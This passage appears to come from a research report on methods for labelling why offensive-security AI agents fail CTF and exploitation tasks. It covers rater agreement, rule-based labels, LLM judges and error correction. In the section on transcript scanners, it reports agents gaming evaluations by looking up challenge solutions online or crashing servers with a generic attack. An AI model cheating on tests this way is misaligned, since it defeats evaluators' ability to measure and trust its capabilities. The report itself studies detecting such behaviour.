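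The second result shows that raters can agree very well about a cause of failure. But a faulty task often leaves evidence that anyone can check, such as a test that rejects a correct answer or an environment that won't start. Raters also don't have to make the harder distinction between faults in the model and faults in its scaffold, since both can be part of the agent's limitations. That distinction matters most in the invented example at the start of this section. An evaluator of exploitation who uses both distinctions should expect raters to agree more about broken tasks than about weak scaffolds, and should report kappa for each.

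### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from how a scheme counts labels. Of the 41 failures that Nishizaka and colleagues labelled, 21 have two weaknesses and 20 have one. Suppose one rater gives a run "plan persistence" and "over-trust in observations", and the other gives it only "plan persistence". If agreement requires identical sets, they disagree. If each of the four weaknesses counts as a separate yes-or-no question, they agree on three of four, or 75%. Dividing the number of labels they share by the number of distinct labels either used gives 50% agreement.

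The separate-question method also makes agreement look higher as the list of categories gets longer. With the 21 categories in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, the same one-label difference would count as 95% agreement, because both raters would have left 19 categories blank. Kappa corrects for much of this, but raw agreement means little unless the study explains how it treated multiple labels.

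Overlapping categories are harder to fix. Deng and colleagues separate capability gaps (Type A), in which the agent describes the right attack but can't carry it out, from complexity barriers (Type B), in which it uses its tools successfully but loses track of what it is doing. An agent might run a scanner correctly, forget a password it has found, describe the right attack and then get the syntax wrong. This failure fits both types, so two careful raters could classify it differently even if both read the log correctly.

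Some categories combine an observation with an explanation. MAST puts "step repetition" and "loss of conversation history" under the heading of specification and system design. Raters can agree that an agent repeated a step because they can see it in the log, but they may not agree that the system's design caused it. The published totals for the heading include these cases either way. High agreement on the 14 types is therefore weaker evidence about the three broad headings, which are closer to causes.

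A long list of failure types gives raters more ways to differ, though some of the best evidence for this comes from language models rather than people. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models labelled the same failures on six tasks, and their kappa for the type of failure was between 0.23 and 0.64. The paper links the low values to tasks with more complex lists of types. These figures include only failures that both models had independently called central and placed at roughly the same steps, so they exclude disagreements on those two difficult questions. Human experts resolved the remaining conflicts.

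Raters who have to choose one error per run need a rule. Zhang and colleagues ask for the decisive error, the one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the rater takes the earliest. The first error of any kind is the easiest to define, but it may have done no harm.

In the hypothetical attack on the note-keeping service, the agent's first serious error was using an offset from the wrong copy of the library. That error was decisive only if, with the right offset, the agent would have built a primitive and reached the flag, neither of which it had done. One rater might expect it to have managed both, while another might think it would have failed at the next stage, in which case the run had no decisive error. Both raters have read the log correctly, but the log doesn't show what the agent would have done with the right offset.

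METR corrected a mistake in each of ten failed GPT-4o runs, and six still failed, so the mistakes it corrected in those six weren't decisive in Zhang and colleagues' sense. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a correction usually changes the chance of success rather than guaranteeing it. A rater asked to name a single decisive step therefore can't be certain of the answer.

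Raters may agree on what the error is but disagree on where it occurred. If an agent writes a faulty script in one message and the script crashes in the next, one rater may mark the script and another the crash. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Annotrace* that ordinary annotation software doesn't represent steps or tool calls, so it is unclear what the smallest unit to label should be. They also say that each study of agent failures builds its own throwaway labelling tool. Differences between studies may therefore come partly from how the software divided the logs.

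Long logs make agreement harder. The transcripts that Cemri and colleagues used averaged more than 15,000 lines. Nobody reads that much text with equal attention, and two raters who skim different parts see different evidence. Long logs also give raters more errors to choose from when they pick the most important one. Deshpande and colleagues found 841 errors in the 148 transcripts of their main dataset, or 5.7 per transcript. If two raters found the same six errors and each picked one at random, they would match only one time in six. Raters don't pick at random, but they may well disagree about which error matters most.

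What raters know beforehand can raise or lower their agreement. People who label failures know that the run failed, which encourages them to see its unusual features as mistakes. They may blame repetition, for example, even though the solved run was more repetitive than the failed one in over a quarter of the pairs in the *Reveree* data. If both raters know the outcome, they may agree more because they blame whatever happened last. If only one has also read the reference solution, they may agree less, since that rater can recognise a wrong offset where the other sees only a loop.

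An evaluator could test for this by removing the end of each log, mixing in some successful runs and asking raters to label the mistakes without telling them which runs succeeded. None of the studies in the table above describes such a test. It would be useful in exploitation, where a promising attack and a hopeless one can look the same until the last few messages.

### Agreeing on the wrong cause

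Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be. In the example with 100 runs, the two raters differed on 25. If every run had exactly one true cause, at least one rater was wrong on each of those 25, so their average accuracy was at most 87.5%. It could have been lower, because both raters could have been wrong about any of the 75 runs they agreed on.

Kappa doesn't correct for mistakes that raters share for the same reason. It subtracts only the agreement we would expect from raters who guess independently. Suppose weak scaffolding caused 40 of 100 failures, but this is visible in the logs of only ten. In the other 30, the scaffold dropped a fact from the model's context and the transcript doesn't record the omission. Two careful raters would both label ten runs "scaffolding" and 90 "skill". Their kappa would be 1 even though both had mislabeled the same 30 runs.

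The risk that raters agree on a wrong label is serious in exploitation because transcripts often lack the agent's hidden reasoning and the state of the target's memory. A second rater who reads the same incomplete log adds no evidence about either. Raters with similar training may also share assumptions, such as that any competent attacker would have checked the library version, and so tend to blame the model. A third expert from the same team would make the labels look more reliable but not make them much more likely to be correct.

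Published labels can also contain plainer mistakes. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) re-examined the TRAIL dataset and found cases in which a rater's written justification contradicted the text the rater had marked. It also found that raters marked related errors inconsistently, sometimes on the model's message and sometimes on the tool's output, and didn't always mark the place where the error began. The critique doesn't show how common these problems are across the dataset, but the raters had debugging experience, and Deshpande and colleagues had described their agreement as high.

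In Deng and colleagues' penetration-testing study, the two researchers ended up agreeing on every label, but better tools and documentation fixed less than half as many failures as expected from the labels.

In KEX-bench, Codex with GPT-5.4 failed some Linux tasks in one run but solved most of them at least once when rerun without changes. Two raters reading the logs of those failures could have agreed every time that the model lacked the skill, yet most of their labels would have been wrong if "lacked the skill" meant that the model couldn't do the task at all.

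## Labelling transcripts with rules and language models

Human raters are also slow. If the UK AI Security Institute's 6,390 transcripts averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them once, which is more than two years of full-time work. A second rater would need the same amount of time.

Reading a random sample works for common failures, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs from the Cybench benchmark. At a rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 100 logs would contain no such case about 74% of the time.

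Evaluators therefore automate the labelling with fixed rules, with an LLM judge (a language model that labels or grades transcripts), or with both.

### Rules applied to the end of a run

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to give each failed run one of six labels. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a now outdated open model. It attempted 40 tasks from Cybench, 200 from NYU CTF and 36 from InterCode CTF, with a limit of 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

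The rules start from the scaffold's record of why the run ended, which is a full context window, the round limit or unknown. If the run reached the round limit, the rules check its last five interactions. They label the run "format mismatch" if the scaffold couldn't parse the output, and "tunnel vision" if the agent issued the same command every time. They label a run "wrong flag" if it failed while the agent was issuing flag-related commands. The remaining runs keep the label "max rounds exceeded" or go into "other".

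The paper's description doesn't make clear which label applies when a run fits two, such as when an agent submits the same wrong flag five times, though the published code should. But the rules take little compute and always give the same log the same label, whereas a human rater or LLM judge might not.

The table gives the average number of failed NYU CTF tasks with each label.

| Label | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
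|---|---|---|---|
| Context window exceeded | 13.4 | 8.3 | 31.5 |
| Format mismatch | 14.3 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Tunnel vision | 33.8 | 33.2 | 21.5 |
| Wrong flag | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Max rounds exceeded | 131.2 | 107.0 | 72.5 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Total failed, of 200 | 194.9 | 193.5 | 193.2 |

Tripling the round limit reduced the number of failures by fewer than two, but it changed the labels of at least a third of them. Format mismatches more than quadrupled. Wei and colleagues suggest that long contexts overwhelm the agent, which may well be true. But the label mostly records what the agent was doing when the scaffold stopped it. A format mismatch at round 30 can at most explain why the agent didn't recover after round 10, not why it hadn't solved the task by then.

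One of the paper's examples is a binary exploitation run with a limit of 60 rounds. The agent produced the same message from the fifth round until the end, which fits "tunnel vision". The message is mostly a few memory addresses printed again and again. Wei and colleagues' default settings capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, so the cap may have cut the message off before the agent made a tool call. The scaffold responded by telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. A model prone to repetition, a short cap and an unhelpful scaffold could all have contributed, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

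The rules can also miss a loop. If an agent repeats itself for 40 rounds and tries something new in the last five, the rules don't label the run "tunnel vision". The rules have no label for refusals, and Wei and colleagues had removed the tool that let the agent give up. A model like AISI's B4, which typed its refusals into the flag submission tool, would probably have counted as submitting wrong flags.

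Changes in label counts are also easy to misread. In one experiment on the InterCode tasks, the model read its failed attempt and wrote advice for the next one. Wei and colleagues credit the advice with improving the agent's formatting, but format mismatches among the remaining failures also fell without it. Over ten attempts, mismatches fell from 2.9 to 0.2 with advice and from 2.4 to 0.1 with repeated runs alone. Total failures also ended up close, at 6.7 with advice and 7.0 without.

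In another experiment, the model redesigned the agent's workflow. Total failures fell from 16.2 to 13.2 and format mismatches fell from 2.9 to zero. "Max rounds exceeded" rose by 2.1, and the remaining four labels fell by a combined 2.2. The runs that had format mismatches may have succeeded after the redesign, or many may have run out of rounds instead. Telling which happened would require following individual tasks from one version of the agent to the other.

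Wei and colleagues developed the categories partly by reading runs themselves, but they report no comparison between the finished rules and human labels.

### Judging the whole run

An LLM judge can use evidence from anywhere in a run and recognise a mistake that nobody wrote a rule for. CTFJudge, the system in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, works in three steps:

1. A language model turns an expert's written solution into a numbered list of steps.
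2. A language model does the same with the agent's log.
3. A judge compares the two lists and scores the agent on six skills. If the agent failed, the judge also gives the main reason and some keywords, and assigns each keyword to one of the 21 failure categories.

The judge therefore works from a summary of the log. This makes long runs manageable, but exploitation failures often depend on details that a summary can leave out. For example, "Calculated the target address and sent the input" could describe an agent with the right offset or the wrong one. In the invented attack on the note-keeping service, a summary might also have omitted the agent's single remark about the library version.

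Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, attempted 50 challenges. The published solve rates imply 207 failures, 49 of them in binary exploitation. But the paper gives label frequencies only for all subjects together, so its ranking of labels may not hold for binary exploitation. It also compares models by their raw number of labels, and presents Claude Sonnet 4's low counts in every category as a sign of robustness. But Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 12 challenges, while Llama 4 Maverick failed 46, so Claude would have had fewer labels even if both models failed for the same reasons in the same proportions.

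The most common label, "Knowledge or Domain Expertise Gap", is hard to verify from a log. The log can show that an agent never tried the technique in the expert's solution, but not whether the agent knew it. A model may know a technique but fail to recall it because the prompt suggests a different approach or the context contains too much other material. Comparing the log with an expert solution also biases the judge towards this label, because the judge, unlike the agent, is given the right technique.

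An evaluator could test the label by asking the model about the technique outside the challenge. If the model can explain when and how to use it, the model probably didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Other runs may also show the model using the technique successfully. If neither check is conclusive, the evaluator can rerun the task both with the original prompt and with a different one that adds no technical information. More successes with the new prompt would suggest poor elicitation.

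One of the paper's case studies shows why other runs matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed a reverse-engineering challenge called maze after running a few basic commands. It never disassembled the program, and the judge gave it zero for all six skills. The paper concludes that the case reveals fundamental gaps in the agent's reverse-engineering abilities. But the same model solved 11 of the 16 reverse-engineering challenges in the same scaffold, so it probably could have disassembled this program. It may still have been unable to solve maze, which required recognising a chess puzzle hidden in self-modifying code, but this run is poor evidence of what it would have understood from the disassembly.

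Comparing a failed run with other runs can also cast doubt on a label that blames the environment. In another case study, DeepSeek V3 correctly turned a file of numbers into a QR code but couldn't scan it, because two decoding tools failed in its sandbox. The paper calls this failure environmental rather than conceptual. However, both Gemini models solved the same challenge in the same scaffold, so the sandbox made the task harder but evidently not impossible.

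The paper reports no comparison between CTFJudge's failure labels and human labels. It names the categories in a chart but doesn't define them. Its ranking of failures is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses.

### Rules for actions and a judge for understanding

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda and colleagues split reverse engineering into eight stages. They use rules wherever an action is enough to show that the agent completed a stage, and use a judge mainly for the four stages that require the agent to understand something.

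| Stage | What the agent has to do | Labelled by | Agreement with a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Identify the type of file | Rules | 15 of 15 |
| Surface mapping | Disassemble or decompile the program | Rules, or the judge if unclear | 15 of 15 |
| Control flow | Understand the program's main branches | Judge | 14 of 15 |
| Algorithm recognition | Spot the main operation on the input | Judge | 14 of 15 |
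| Algorithm naming | Name that operation | Judge | 13 of 15 |
| Constraint extraction | State the conditions a correct input must meet | Judge | 12 of 15 |
| Solver | Build something to produce the answer | Rules | 15 of 15 |
| Flag | Submit the correct flag | Rules | 15 of 15 |

The rules check the agent's tool calls and their outputs, and can confirm a stage, rule it out or leave it undecided. For example, they rule out surface mapping if the agent never called a disassembler or decompiler. They count only commands the agent ran, so a plan that says "now I'll build a solver" earns no credit.

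The judge decides the stages that the rules leave undecided. It receives the planning agent's reasoning, the real tool calls and outputs, and a short description of the solution without the flag. It must cite and quote a step in the run for each stage it credits. Benkraouda and colleagues remove the submitted flag, the true flag and any message about whether the answer was correct, so that the judge doesn't credit an agent with understanding the program just because it solved the challenge. The judge might still infer the outcome from a run's length, since failed runs lasted much longer than solved ones.

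The rule for the solver stage detects whether the agent built a solver, but not whether the solver was any good. On the easier challenges, from picoCTF, 92% of failed runs reached this stage, compared with 71% of solved runs. An agent can find an easy flag without building a solver, and a failed run may include several useless solvers.

Requiring the judge to provide a quotation probably disadvantages agents that write little. An agent might work out the conditions in hidden reasoning and go straight to a correct script. A human expert could infer from the script that the agent had understood the program, but the judge might find no sentence to quote.

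### A check on 15 runs

Benkraouda and colleagues compared *Reveree*'s labels with those of one human expert, a co-author with eight years' experience in reverse engineering. The expert labelled all eight stages in 15 runs, making 120 decisions, and agreed with the system on 113 (94.2%).

This headline figure includes 60 decisions on the stages handled mainly by rules, such as whether the agent submitted the correct flag, all of which matched. On the four judged stages, agreement was 53 of 60 (88.3%). On constraint extraction, the hardest stage, it was 12 of 15 (80%), with a 95% interval from 55% to 93%.

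Four of the seven disagreements came from one solved run, in which the expert credited all four judged stages and the judge credited none. The table implies that two of the other three were over constraint extraction. The judge was too strict in both. In the last, the judge accepted an algorithm name that the expert rejected. The disagreements therefore affected three or four of the 15 runs, and the judge matched the expert on all four stages in only the other 11 or 12.

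The published interval for the judged stages, 78% to 94%, is too narrow because it assumes the 60 decisions are independent. A judge that misunderstands a run will often get several of that run's stages wrong, as this one did. If we allow for that, the 60 decisions carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 68% to 96%. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the 15 runs cover only 12 different challenges.

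The judged stages are important to the study's conclusions. On the NYU-CTF challenges, agents recognised the algorithm in 76% of solved runs and 46% of failed runs. They extracted constraints in 49% of solved runs and 19% of failed runs. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they don't understand the program.

The known errors don't undermine this conclusion much. The judge missed all four stages in a solved run, and correcting that kind of mistake would make the gap larger. But only six of the 15 checked runs were failures, too few to estimate how often the judge overlooks understanding in failed runs. The failed runs also include more of the hard challenges, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than a particular weakness of the agents.

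### Transcript scanners

Hamin and Edelman describe a narrower use of language models. CAISI built a tool that searched its old transcripts for cheating, without trying to explain every run. Some agents had looked up solutions to Cybench challenges online. In an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known vulnerabilities, the agent succeeded in at least 4.8% of the logs by crashing the server with a generic attack. On a stage scale, such a run might not count as reaching a PoC, because the crash didn't come from the intended bug.

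CAISI staff reviewed every successful case of cheating that they reported. This protects well against false alarms but doesn't show how many cases the tool missed, so CAISI presents its percentages as lower bounds.

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes later work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other evaluators on how to build these tools. CAISI and its partners recommend repeated rounds of design and validation for each scanner, the component that searches transcripts for a given behaviour. The case studies use Inspect Scout, an open-source framework that AISI built with Meridian Labs. A scanner's accuracy depends on the question, the language model that answers it and the transcripts, so a framework like this has no single error rate. An evaluator who changes any of the three needs to check the scanner again.

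### Measuring a judge's errors

Overall accuracy can hide a very bad label. Suppose 2% of failed runs contain a refusal. A judge finds 80% of those refusals and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other runs. It will be right about 95% of all runs, but three-quarters of the refusals it reports will be false. The share of runs it labels is:

observed share = true share × s + (1 − true share) × f

Here s is the share of real cases that the judge finds, and f is the share of other runs that it labels wrongly. In this example, the observed share is 6.5%, more than three times the true one. An evaluator who has measured both error rates can correct for them:

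true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

These error rates differ between labels, so each label needs its own estimates. The correction fixes only the total and doesn't identify which runs are mislabelled.

Estimating s requires finding cases the judge missed, so the human raters need a random sample that includes runs the judge did not label. Measuring an s of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 real cases. If the behaviour occurs in one failed run in ten, raters would have to read about 600 failed runs to find 60. They can read fewer if they sample the labelled runs more heavily than the unlabelled ones, choose at random within each group, and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. The runs should also come from many different challenges.

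At least two people should label the sample independently, without seeing the judge's answers. *Reveree*'s check had only one expert, so the 80% agreement on constraint extraction is hard to interpret. If a second expert had also agreed with the first 80% of the time, the judge would agree with the first expert about as often as another human would. If the two experts had agreed nearly every time, most of the disagreements between the judge and the first expert would probably be the judge's mistakes.

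Evaluators usually improve a judge's instructions by looking at its errors, so they need to keep the runs they used for this out of the final sample. Otherwise the judge's error rates will look lower than they are. METR keeps its development tasks separate from its test tasks for the same reason.

A judge needs to be checked again for each new agent model, because models express the same behaviour differently. A judge tested only on agents that refuse in their messages might miss a model like B4. *Reveree*'s sample contained no runs by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 mini, three of the nine models in the study. If the judge is less accurate for one of them, its errors could be mistaken for a difference in how well that model understands programs.
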